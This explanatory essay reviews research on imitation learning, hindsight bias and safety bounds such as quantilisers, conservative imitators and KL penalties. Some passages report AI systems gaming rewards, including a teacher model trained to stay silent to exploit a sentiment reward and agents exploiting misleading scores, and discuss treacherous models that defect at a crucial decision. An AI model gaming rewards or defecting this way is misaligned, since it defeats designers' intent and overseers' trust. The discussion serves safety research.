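Predictive inverse dynamics models also choose acts by conditioning on a future, yet they can learn from fewer demonstrations than ordinary imitators. *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?* (Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out to explain why. In these models, a state predictor forecasts a later situation from the present one, and an inverse dynamics model then estimates which act leads from the present situation to the forecast one. This estimate is outcome-informed, with the forecast in place of the outcome o.

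The constructed gamble shows why this need not cause the earlier failure. Suppose the system first draws a payoff at random in the proportions found in the records: 90 per cent of draws give 1, 9.5 per cent give 0 and 0.5 per cent give 10. It then does what people who got that payoff had done, so it plays safe after drawing 1 and gambles after drawing 0 or 10. It therefore gambles 10 per cent of the time, as often as people do, and earns 0.95 on average. When it draws a 10 and gambles, it will usually win nothing, but that doesn't matter, because the drawn payoffs only have to occur as often as the real ones.

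This is the averaging identity from the previous section, which Schäfer and colleagues use as their starting equation. It explains why the method can be sound. The inverse model gambles every time when an operator sets the target to 10, but it imitates faithfully when a forecaster supplies futures with the right frequencies.

The identity doesn't explain why the method needs fewer demonstrations, since it shows only that both routes lead to the same act probability. In the first experiment, a human player recorded 50 runs on each of four simple two-dimensional maps, steering a box to a series of goals. Behavioural cloning needed about three times as many runs as the predictive method to reach the same performance, and up to five times as many on one map. The second experiment used a commercial 3D video game, *Bleeding Edge*, in which the system had to follow a 36-second course with 11 milestones,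 working from the video images in real time. The predictive method reached 87 per cent of the milestones with 15 demonstrations, while cloning needed 25 to reach 81 per cent.

Schäfer and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced uncertainty. They prove in their first theorem that knowing the true future state can only improve predictions of the act, by an amount that depends on how much the expected act differs from one future to another. In the gamble, the payoff always reveals the act, so knowing the payoff makes the prediction perfect. But this advantage is available only when scoring past cases, because a system in use doesn't know the true future state. A forecast it makes from the present situation contains no information about the person's next act beyond what is already in that situation. In the gamble, a system that draws a payoff and then acts will match a given person's choice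 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), the same rate as a plain imitator that gambles at random one time in ten.

Their later results subtract a penalty for the forecaster's errors, and the conference version, *When Does Predictive Inverse Dynamics Outperform Behavior Cloning?*, adds that forecasting brings extra variance. But even a forecaster that got the frequency of every future exactly right would not know which one a particular person was about to bring about, so the theorem seems a weak explanation of the gains.

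A more convincing one comes from *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026), which argues that the inverse model is often much simpler than the expert's policy and so takes fewer examples to learn. In a maze, anyone who sees where a player stood before and after a step can tell which way the player moved. Predicting the step in advance requires knowing the maze and the goal. The forecaster has to supply that knowledge, but a simple method can be enough if the demonstrations cover the route. On the two-dimensional maps, Schäfer and colleagues' forecaster looked up the recorded moment most like the present one and read off what came next. In the 3D game, it followed a single recorded run, moment by moment. A forecaster can also learn from recordings that don't show which acts the person took, such as ordinary video.

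These lookups return one future instead of drawing futures in the right proportions, so the averaging identity doesn't strictly apply to the systems tested. In the gamble, a system whose lookup always returned the most common payoff would never gamble. It would earn more than people do but miss a tenth of their behaviour. The experiments counted goals and milestones reached, so they would not reveal such an omission. They are good evidence that the method completes tasks after few demonstrations, but they provide little evidence about whether it reproduces rare human acts at the right rate.

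The quality of the forecasts matters. When a planning program supplied the demonstrations in place of the human player, its runs varied less, the forecasts became more accurate, and the predictive method reached a 90 per cent threshold with a fifth of the runs. Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* acknowledges that unreliable forecasts can make the method worse than cloning. It describes the method as making a person's intent explicit. That description fits when the forecast is a player's position one step later, which mostly reflects the player's choice. It would not fit the 95 gamblers who ended up with nothing, because none of them intended to lose their money.

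### When an imitator learns from its own acts

An imitator that leaves out every outcome can still go wrong when it takes several acts in a row, because it predicts each act from a history that includes its own earlier ones. If a well-informed person had taken those earlier acts, they would be evidence of what that person knew. The imitator mistakenly treats its own acts as the same kind of evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion, and their simplest example is the box with the prize or the frog.

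In the earlier example of the doctor who feels for swellings, 10 per cent of patients have one, and the doctor scans 64 per cent of those patients and 4 per cent of the rest. An imitator that sees only the chart should order scans at random for 10 per cent of patients. Suppose it has just ordered one and now has to decide whether to call in a surgeon, which the doctor does only for patients with a swelling. If it treats the scan as though the doctor had ordered it, it calculates

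odds of a swelling = 1/9 × 0.64/0.04 = 16/9

which is a probability of 64 per cent. It therefore calls in a surgeon for 64 per cent of the patients it scans. The true probability of a swelling is still 10 per cent, because the imitator chose those patients at random.

The remedy is to treat the system's own acts as interventions, so that choosing an act does not count as evidence. The calculation then omits the factor 0.64/0.04, which measures how strongly the act would indicate a swelling if the doctor had chosen it, and the odds stay at 1 to 9. Later observations, such as the result of the scan, still count as evidence.

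The same rule corrects the model's behavior in the gamble. A target payoff of 10 is not evidence of anything, so it no longer changes the model's estimate, and the model goes back to gambling one time in ten.

Ortega and colleagues illustrated the difference with a row of slot machines and an expert who knows which is best but sometimes plays another. They ran an imitator of this expert for 20 rounds at a time. In three runs the imitator counted its own choices as evidence, and in two of these it settled on the wrong machine. In one of those two, it played that machine in 19 of the 20 rounds, although the machine paid out only five times. In three other runs the imitator treated its choices as interventions. It tried several machines and was mostly playing the best one by the end of each run. Six short runs illustrate the difference more than they test it, but the results fit what the mathematics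 predicts.

The same difficulty arises in language models because each word they write becomes part of the text they continue. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper without evidence of who wrote it. The model then continues as though Maxwell had been established, because the people who wrote its training texts usually knew the authors they named. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the rest of the conversation reveals the hidden facts, and serious when it is ambiguous. They also warn that if a model's own writing gets into the data for its next round of training, that writing will confirm the model's earlier guesses.

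Leaving out a factor is easy when someone has written down the hidden facts and their probabilities. A large neural network contains no such list, so Ortega and colleagues propose a training procedure they call counterfactual teaching. The imitator predicts what the expert would do, then chooses its own act. The expert, who can see the hidden facts, reveals what they would have done, and training scores the imitator's prediction against that answer. The next round continues from the imitator's own act. In the doctor's case, the imitator would see many scans that it had ordered at random, each followed by the doctor's view on whether to call a surgeon. It would learn that its own decision to order a scan is not evidence of a swelling.

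This requires an expert who is available throughout training. Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert, because once the imitator does something different from what was recorded, the record no longer shows what would have happened next. Switching to another record that contains the imitator's act doesn't help, because the hidden facts may have been different in that case. Even a data set containing every possible sequence of events would have this flaw. Ortega and colleagues left the problem open in 2021 and concluded that learning from demonstrations alone requires assumptions about what the expert might have known.

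Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy that doesn't need an expert. They trained the model further on its own attempts. Their first experiment used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings for the other five changed each time and were known only to the expert players. A model trained on the experts' games learned that the lock opened whenever a player finished setting the switches, so it predicted success after its own guesses too. The researchers then let it play, marked its failed attempts as failures, and trained it on the results. The gap between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on their measure. Its rate of finding the code barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, so the training reduced its false confidence without giving it the experts' knowledge.

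They also identified a related error in which the model misjudges its own future acts, even though no facts about the world are hidden from it. Their example is a game of three rounds in which a player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, an opening diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time, because most of them pick a heart later. Two thirds of the winners therefore opened with a heart. A model conditioned on winning copies this and opens with a heart two times in three, as if a random player were going to choose the other two cards. But after an opening diamond, the model itself would play two more diamonds and win for certain.

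Retraining the model on its own wins gradually corrects this. At first the odds of opening with a diamond are 1 to 2. The model always wins after a diamond and wins half the time after a heart, so each round of keeping only the wins doubles those odds, to 1 to 1, then 2 to 1, then 4 to 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this leads in the limit to the best possible policy, as long as the original players tried every act at least occasionally. In an experiment with noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the average score of a model conditioned on winning from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, with a draw counting as half a win. Their measure of the underlying mismatch did not fall steadily over those rounds, and they prove only that it vanishes in the limit.

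Retraining a model on its own successes defeats the purpose of imitation, because it gradually replaces the human's choices with whatever wins. The players in the card game opened with a diamond half the time, but a model that keeps retraining on its own wins ends up always doing so. Counterfactual teaching keeps the human's choices as the standard. Douglas and colleagues also suggest that developers might sometimes want to leave these errors uncorrected, since a model that misjudges its own future acts is less able to carry out long plans that could do harm.

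*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) extends the rule about interventions into a general theory of imitation. The system starts with every computer program that could generate a history of acts and observations, and gives shorter programs more weight. After each step, it reweights the programs by how well they predicted the observation, ignoring how well they predicted the system's own act. It then draws its next act from the programs' weighted predictions.

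Ortega proves that the total divergence between the system's acts and those of its target is finite, for any target whose behaviour a computer program could generate. Large deviations can therefore happen only a limited number of times, however long the system runs. If the target always does the same thing in the same circumstances, the expected number of mismatches is also finite. The result applies when the system sometimes observes what the target would have done and sometimes has to act in its place. The full calculation ranges over all possible programs, so no real computer can carry it out. The theorem therefore shows what correct imitation would achieve in principle, but not how close a trained network can come.

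## Why does overestimating an act's probability weaken safety guarantees?

A faithful imitator is about as safe and about as capable as the person it imitates. Several proposals aim for a system that does better than the person but behaves similarly enough to keep some of the safety. They measure similarity using the probability that the person would take each act, assuming that anything people do often is fairly safe. If the estimated probability of a harmful act is too high, the system has more freedom to take that act than its designers intended.

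### The quantiliser and its bound

Jessica Taylor proposed the simplest system of this type, the *quantiliser*. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the acts that a trusted policy, such as a human's, might take, weighting each act by how likely the policy is to take it (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

In a hypothetical example, a doctor sees 10,000 patients with vague symptoms. The doctor orders blood tests for 8,999, scans for 1,000, and exploratory surgery for one. A hospital wants a system that finds more tumours, so it scores each act by the share of tumours found. Surgery scores highest, but the score doesn't include the harm of operating on so little evidence. A system that maximised the score would operate on everyone. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks from the top-scoring tenth of the doctor's 10,000 decisions, which are the one operation and 999 of the scans.

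| | Blood test | Scan | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitator (q = 1) | 89.99% | 10% | 0.01% |
| q = 0.1 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| q = 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| q = 0.0001 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they sum to one. It therefore never takes an act more than 1/q times as often as the trusted policy does. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves this formally. Writing Q(a|s) for the quantiliser's probability of an act:

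Q(a|s) ≤ P(a|s) / q

Now let c(a) be the expected harm from an act, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all acts gives

expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ expected harm from the trusted policy / q

So a quantiliser with q = 0.1 does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the trusted policy, and one with q = 0.01 does at most 100 times as much, no matter how badly the score is designed. Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected score under the same limit on harm.

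The quantiliser's bound is an instance of the 1/P(o|s) limit on how much an outcome can raise an estimate. Choosing from the top fraction q of acts amounts to conditioning on the outcome "this act was among the best-scoring fraction q", which has probability q. A quantiliser therefore acts on an outcome-informed estimate, which can exceed the original estimate by a factor of at most 1/q.

The requirement that c(a) is never negative rules out hidden benefits. Suppose the doctor's blood tests also catch diabetes, which the score doesn't measure. The quantiliser with q = 0.1 orders no blood tests, so it loses that benefit for every patient, and the bound doesn't include the loss. Carey shows that the guarantee weakens as the possible hidden benefits grow, and that with no limit on them, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

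Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the aim was to stay up and travel. Systems that maximised the score exploited it in all three tasks, and quantilisers achieved the real aim better than those systems did. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. The guarantee applied only in pinball. Carey points out that the guarantee assumes access to the true distribution of human behaviour, whereas the quantilisers used a trained network that approximated the distribution implied by a sample (380 recorded games for pinball).

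### What an overestimate does

Suppose the quantiliser's estimates can exceed the true act probabilities by up to a factor k. Its probability of taking an act is at most the estimate divided by q, and the estimate is at most k × P(a|s), so

expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (k/q) × expected harm from the trusted policy

If a person acting alone has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. If it can overestimate the probability of a human act by a factor of 1,000, the bound rises to one in ten. In the hospital, a model that estimates that doctors operate on 100 patients in 10,000, when they operate on only one, overestimates the probability of surgery by a factor of k = 100. With q = 0.1 the quantiliser then operates on 10 per cent of patients, and with q = 0.01 it operates on all of them.

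Only overestimates of harmful acts raise the expected harm, and those acts are usually rare. Ordinary training is poor at correcting overestimates of rare acts. Suppose an otherwise accurate imitator gives a one-in-a-million harmful act a probability of one in a thousand. Its k for that act is 1,000, but it loses only about 0.0014 bits per decision under the logarithmic score, because the error takes only about a thousandth of the probability away from all other acts.

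Hindsight about the outcome can raise k to at most 1/P(o|s). If an archive keeps only the 18 per cent of cases in which the hospital caught the tumour, k is at most about 5.6. For k to reach 1,000, the engineers would have to train on outcomes that occur in no more than one case in a thousand, such as those in a collection of famous diagnoses. This limit does not apply when a model explains an act it has already seen. If doctors choose surgery in one case in 10,000, but the model finds a story in which surgery was 90 per cent likely and reports that as the act's probability, k is 9,000.

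Errors also multiply over a series of acts. If a system quantilises each of ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, it can make a particular harmful sequence 10^10 times as likely as the person would. MIRI mentions repeated decisions as a known weakness of quantilisers. Treating the whole plan as a single act avoids this, because the system then divides by q only once, but the probability estimate has to be right for the whole plan. If a model overestimates the probability of every step of a 100-step plan by 10 per cent, it overestimates the plan's probability by a factor of 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000.

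*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a blog post, considers building a quantiliser by asking a language model what a good person would do, drawing many answers and keeping the best. Keeping the best of n answers makes any one answer at most n times as likely, so this is roughly a quantiliser with q = 1/n. The post questions whether this is worth doing. Stronger selection makes the system both more capable and more dangerous, and makes the chosen answer more likely to come from something other than a human, such as the model's portrayal of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. For an answer that no real person would give, the true probability is zero, so k has no upper limit. One commenter replied that quantilisers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour at all, and that a training distribution that was unsafe to begin with is a bigger worry than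 the filtering. That seems right, and k measures how serious the problem with the starting distribution is.

### Does a good predictor leave anything to choose from?

A quantiliser needs some spread in the human's behaviour, but a very good predictor, given enough detail about the person and the situation, might assign nearly all the probability to one act. If it assigns 99.9 per cent to a blood test, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 orders a blood test at least 99 per cent of the time and is hardly more useful than an imitator. A worse predictor would leave more spread, but some of it would come from the predictor's inaccuracy, and the quantiliser would be choosing among acts that the person would never take. The person could add spread by randomising on purpose, but it is unclear how to do that well.

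One reply is that people often fail to act on a plan because it didn't occur to them, not because they considered it and thought it was bad. Designers could therefore use a distribution over starting thoughts, asking what the person would do if the options came in a different order, the room were slightly warmer, or a random word had just come to mind, and then combine the answers. This can go wrong when the change is itself relevant to the decision, such as changing the temperature when someone is deciding whether to wear a jacket.

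The reply restores the spread by estimating the act's probability without information about what the person happened to be thinking. If the starting thoughts occur in the model as often as they do in life, the result is an ordinary act probability and the bound holds for it. If designers invent the starting thoughts, the bound compares the system with a person in an invented state of mind, who may be more dangerous than the real person. If designers favour starting thoughts that lead to impressive plans, they overestimate the probability of those plans in the same way as the model that explained the doctor's scan with a well-chosen memory.

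### An imitator that underestimates on purpose

Because overestimates weaken safety guarantees, an imitator could be designed to err toward underestimating instead. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that learns while it works and can ask the person it imitates to take over at any point.

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the person, each with a prior weight. Whenever the person makes a choice, the imitator increases the weight of the models that predicted it well. Before each decision, it ranks the models by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. It then gives each act the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability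 that the imitator asks the person to choose instead.

In a constructed case with α = 0.05, three models of the doctor remain:

| | Weight | Blood test | Scan | Surgery | Ask the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 90% | 10% | 0% | |
| Model B | 30% | 80% | 20% | 0% | |
| Model C | 10% | 85% | 5% | 10% | |
| Weighted average | | 86.5% | 12.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Conservative imitator | | 80% | 5% | 0% | 15% |

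The weighted average is the standard Bayesian prediction. If model A is correct, the doctor never operates on these patients and neither does the conservative imitator, but an imitator that uses the average operates on one in a hundred. As long as the conservative imitator keeps the correct model, its probability of taking any act is no higher than the person's, so k is at most one.

The guarantee has several parts. Let w be the prior weight of the correct model and N the number of possible acts. The correct model stays on the shortlist for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The asking probability shrinks over time, in the sense that

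expected sum over all decisions of (asking probability)³ ≤ N × (24/w + 12) / α³

If the correct model stays on the shortlist, the imitator's behaviour converges on the person's, and any event that is very unlikely with the person in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. The upper bound on the event's probability under the imitator approaches zero as its probability under the person does, but only at the rate of a power of the logarithm of that probability, so making a disaster a thousand times less likely under the person lowers the bound only slightly. Unlike earlier results, these don't require an environment that resets after a mistake.

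The proofs assume that the correct model is on the initial list. Cohen and colleagues admit that this assumption is often unrealistic, since no program exactly matches a human. Designers also have to set α well below w without knowing w. The result about unlikely events also assumes that the world responds to an act the same way whether the person or the imitator chose it.

Even when these assumptions hold, the limit on asking is loose. With three acts, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the right-hand side is about 7 × 10^15, so the imitator could ask about every decision throughout a hospital's existence without exceeding the limit. In a simulation, an imitator asked far less often. It learned to choose restaurants in the style of a travel agent with three fussy clients, starting from about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, more than a third of which brought a client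 request, it asked for help about 487 times on average. Clients would leave once it became clear that the choices did not follow their tastes, but none left in 20 runs. The possible models were chosen to include the correct one, so the simulation didn't test what happens when it is missing.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) announced the result on the AI Alignment Forum, where Christiano questioned how many times the imitator would have to query the person. He worried about wrong models that predict perfectly until one crucial decision and then recommend a catastrophic act. If there are N such models and each fails at a different decision, the person may have to step in about N times. If the correct model takes 100 more bits to describe than the shortest treacherous one, N could be around 2^100.

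Cohen replied that most wrong models would make mistakes early and drop out quickly. He also expected treacherous models to defect at the same few important moments, so that asking once would expose many of them. He thought the correct model should be simpler, because a treacherous one has to compute both the correct prediction and when to deviate from it. Christiano answered that a moment when many models defect is a bad time to defect, because the disagreement will prompt the imitator to ask. He added that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, as when a short program generates a long one and runs it. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, sketched a rule under which the imitator asks only when the treacherous models have enough combined weight to change the answer. Christiano agreed that this settles the issue of how many questions are needed for people who always act the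 same way in the same situation, provided that the treacherous models' total weight is not vastly greater than the correct model's. He thought there was a significant chance that the ratio is 2^100 or more, so the dispute depends on how much weight a realistic prior gives to the correct model, which nobody has measured.

### Staying close to an imperfect imitator

Developers of language models commonly use a softer limit than a quantiliser's. They train a base model to predict human text, then train it further to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Distance from the base model is usually measured by the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained system's probability for an act to the base model's, averaged over the trained system's acts. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*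 (2026) describes this penalty as the most common way to keep a system from exploiting errors in a learned reward.

An overestimate in the base model passes straight through this penalty. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators with rewards, gives the formula for the best possible policy under it. For any two outputs x and y,

p(x)/p(y) = base(x)/base(y) × exp((R(x) − R(y))/β)

where R is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. If the base model makes x look k times too likely and is right about y, the trained system's odds of producing x over y are also k times too high.

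Developers can instead set a fixed limit on the divergence. If a system switches entirely to a behaviour to which the base model gives probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p) nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows anything the base model would do once in about 22,000 tries. Overestimating a behaviour's probability by a factor of 1,000 lowers its divergence by 6.9 nats, more than two thirds of that limit.

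Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that an imitator will make such overestimates even when it reasons perfectly. They first observe that training an imitator makes the person's divergence from the model small, but this does not ensure that a system close to the model is also close to the person. Suppose a doctor never operates, a model of the doctor gives surgery a tiny probability, and a trained system copies the model exactly. The doctor's divergence from the model is small, and the system's is zero. But the system's divergence from the doctor is infinite, because the system sometimes operates and the doctor never does.

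Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator in new situations. Like Ortega's, this imitator starts from every possible program and favours the shorter ones. Each model has a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then does whatever earns the most reward. If describing the event and the reward takes 20 extra bits, the twin starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. More data doesn't change this ratio before the event, because both make the same predictions until then. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives at least about a one-in-a-million chance to reward-maximising behaviour, even if the person would never behave that way, and a system with a budget of 20 bits (about 14 nats) can adopt that behaviour completely. Cohen and colleagues also prove that there are always simple unprecedented events still to come, because the complexity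 of the simplest one grows extremely slowly. Unlike hindsight bias, this error comes from the imitator's uncertainty about situations it has never seen, and the trained system exploits that uncertainty.

An experiment tested whether something similar happens in practice. The base model, Mixtral, wrote a conversation between a teacher and a student, and a second system was trained to take over the teacher's lines. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. With a total budget of 20 nats, the system learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply was scored as neutral, which gave half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the budget, but after them the base model assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the system did this only some of the time. Another language model compared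 transcripts and rated the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7 per cent of cases and better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7 per cent.

Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations consists of a teacher repeatedly ignoring remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, Mixtral overestimated the probability of this behaviour, but they did not count real conversations, so k remains a guess. The experiment also doesn't test part of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. But it does show that a small total budget can allow a complete change of behaviour. In longer conversations, the 20-nat system was silent even more of the time, although its budget per word was smaller.

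Their remedy is to measure distance from the conservative imitator instead. If the correct model is on its shortlist, the conservative imitator never gives an act a higher probability than the person does, so any system within a given budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. They summarise this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The system must be free to ask for help, because sometimes no act will fit the budget. Nobody knew how to compute a good approximation of the conservative imitator for a large network, and the conference version, *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), still presents the remedy as a theoretical alternative. An obvious approximation is to use several trained networks as the shortlist, but the 2024 paper warns against relying on it where catastrophes are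 possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the plausible models.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) develops a practical method close to this. It draws an output from the average of several models, accepts it with a probability that depends on the lowest probabilities the models assign it, and abstains if it has accepted nothing after R tries. For the three models of the doctor, with R = 1 and only the lowest probability counted, it orders blood tests for 80 per cent of patients, scans 5 per cent, never operates, and abstains for 15 per cent. These rates are the same as the conservative imitator's. More tries reduce abstentions, but can make an output up to R times as likely as it is with one try.

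Abstaining has a downside, so *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changes the method to abstain less often. In one version, if every try fails, the algorithm tosses a coin and, on heads, returns one of the rejected outputs, favouring those that came closest to acceptance. With the three doctor models and a single try, this version would again choose surgery for about 1.7 per cent of patients. More tries make that much rarer, but an act that one model gives zero probability is possible again.

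Other researchers build the caution into the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that systems with a reward model trained to underestimate rewards did better without a KL penalty than with one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to picking the best of several answers and proves, for simplified models, that it improves on ordinary selection. These methods make the system depend less on the base model's probabilities, so an inflated k does less harm. But safety then depends on the reward being low for every harmful act, including ones nobody anticipated. Starting from human behaviour was appealing because it did not require such a reward.

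Designers can also omit the reward. For a plain imitator q is 1, so with a k of 1,000 the bound in the earlier example falls from one in ten to one in a thousand. Nothing then searches for acts whose estimated probabilities are too high. Cohen and colleagues note that the simple behaviours their trained system exploited rarely appear in samples from the imitator alone. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and rejects all six.

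## Do people and language models judge past choices by their outcomes?

An imitator can pick up hindsight bias from the people who write and select its training data, or from its own knowledge of later events. Researchers have studied both sources. In the doctor's case, they could ask how likely a tumour was (the probability of an event), whether the scan was a sensible choice (the quality of a decision), or how likely this doctor was to order it (the probability of an act). Knowing the outcome can distort all three answers, but very few studies measure the probability of an act, which is what an imitator needs to estimate.

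### Experiments on people

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, had students read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one. They then estimated the same probabilities "in the light of the information appearing in the passage". These are the average estimates for the Gurkha war, from groups of 20 students:

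| Outcome | Students who read no outcome | Students who read that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Presenting an outcome as true raised the average probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, which covered four events and several groups of students. The mean increase was 10.8 percentage points. The odds roughly doubled, and they rose most for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. In a second experiment, students who had read an outcome tried to answer as if they hadn't, and overestimated what they would have known. In a third, students overestimated what other people had known.

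Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The entry lists the other two attempts, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen and colleagues also successfully repeated a related experiment from 1977, finding an effect of 0.40 among 608 participants. The failures are a reason to doubt the size of the original effect, but researchers have found hindsight bias with many other materials and methods.

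Some of those methods resemble imitation. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg et al., 2016) describes experiments in which people learn a fact, such as that a piano has 88 keys, and then estimate what someone who didn't know it would say. If uninformed people would guess about 50, informed people tend to predict an answer closer to 88. Giving an answer is an act, so the informed people are making a biased prediction of what another person would do.

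The bias can also go the other way. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read about a fictional battle that the better-disciplined army lost. These people gave higher estimates of how confident an uninformed person would be in that army's victory than people who had not read the result. Engineers therefore can't correct for hindsight by subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate.

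People's views of whether a decision was acceptable also depend on its outcome. The blog post *Hindsight bias* summarises an experiment, based on a real court case, that Kamin and Rachlinski published in 1995. A city had decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge, although a blockage there could cause a flood. Participants were told to find the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76 per cent thought precautions were unnecessary and 24 per cent did not. Of those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57 per cent found the city negligent.

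Following a 1988 paper by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, psychologists use the term "outcome bias" for judging a decision by its result instead of by the information available at the time. The flood experiment measures a mixture of outcome bias and hindsight bias, because it defined a bad decision by the probability of a flood. It did not measure how likely people thought a city was to hire a watcher.

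Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. A third group in the flood experiment knew about the flood and had been told to avoid hindsight bias, but 56 per cent still found the city negligent. Bernstein and colleagues cite several other studies in which warnings failed. They also report that the bias disappears when researchers discredit the answer participants have learned, but nobody can honestly discredit a true outcome.

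Asking people to consider the opposite seems more promising. A reader's comment on the blog post mentions a study by Fischhoff in which arguing for a result that had not happened apparently reduced the bias, though the commenter had been unable to read the study and did not know how large the effect was. The comment also mentions a study in which people interpreted research findings more fairly after imagining that the same methods had produced different results. This fits one explanation that Bernstein and colleagues discuss, that people who know an answer more easily remember facts that support it. Looking for arguments on the other side may help them remember other facts.

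### When the shift is reasonable

Some of the shift may be correct updating. Fischhoff gave the example of a judge who knows of four wars just like the one in the passage, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win a fifth such war, the judge should raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha win above 50 per cent, because the result is evidence about how these wars go. Fischhoff doubted that this explained what his students did, but he accepted that nobody can establish the right probability for a unique event.

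This defence is weaker when people have to say what they would have thought without knowing the outcome. Wilson, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *A Rational Account of Anchor Effects in Hindsight Bias*, offer a different defence for people who are trying to recall an earlier estimate. If the memory is vague, the correct answer is evidence about the estimate, because people's guesses usually bear some relation to the truth. Let m be the remembered estimate and c the correct answer. Let V be the variance of the error in memory, and W the variance of the gap between people's estimates and correct answers. The best reconstruction is then

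(W × m + V × c) / (W + V)

Suppose someone vaguely remembers guessing that a piano has 50 keys, and then learns that it has 88. If the two variances are equal, the best reconstruction of the guess is 69. If the memory is sharper, with V a quarter of W, it is 57.6. The full model also gives less weight to answers that are implausibly far from the remembered estimate. It reproduces the general pattern of an earlier experiment, in which people's recollections shifted more towards a number the further it was from their original estimate, but only up to a point. It does not reproduce the finding that low numbers had more influence than high ones.

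On this account, people recall their guesses by using everything they now know, as the insurance investigator did to reconstruct the missing paperwork. That is sensible if the aim is to recover one particular guess. But the recollections would contain hindsight even though people had reasoned perfectly, so an imitator trained on them would make better guesses than the people it was supposed to imitate.

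### How hindsight gets into training data

People usually describe, label and select demonstrations after the event. Fischhoff's students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in the passage was to the outcome. Students who had read of a British victory gave an average of 5.78 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who had read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11. A doctor who writes up a case after the diagnosis makes similar judgments about which facts to include.

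Zhu and colleagues found that 52 per cent of the patient histories in discharge summaries contained a word for the diagnosis, and that at least 42 per cent listed a procedure that doctors had performed. If engineers used these histories to describe the situation to an imitator, some would contain the act that the imitator was supposed to predict.

The researchers had a language model write summaries of the period before each patient reached hospital, then rejected any that stated the diagnosis. Of the summaries that passed, 47 per cent still contained a diagnosis word. Many of the other telling words described symptoms, such as "melena", the black stools that are a sign of bleeding in the gut. The text alone doesn't show whether a patient mentioned these symptoms on arrival or a doctor picked them out later.

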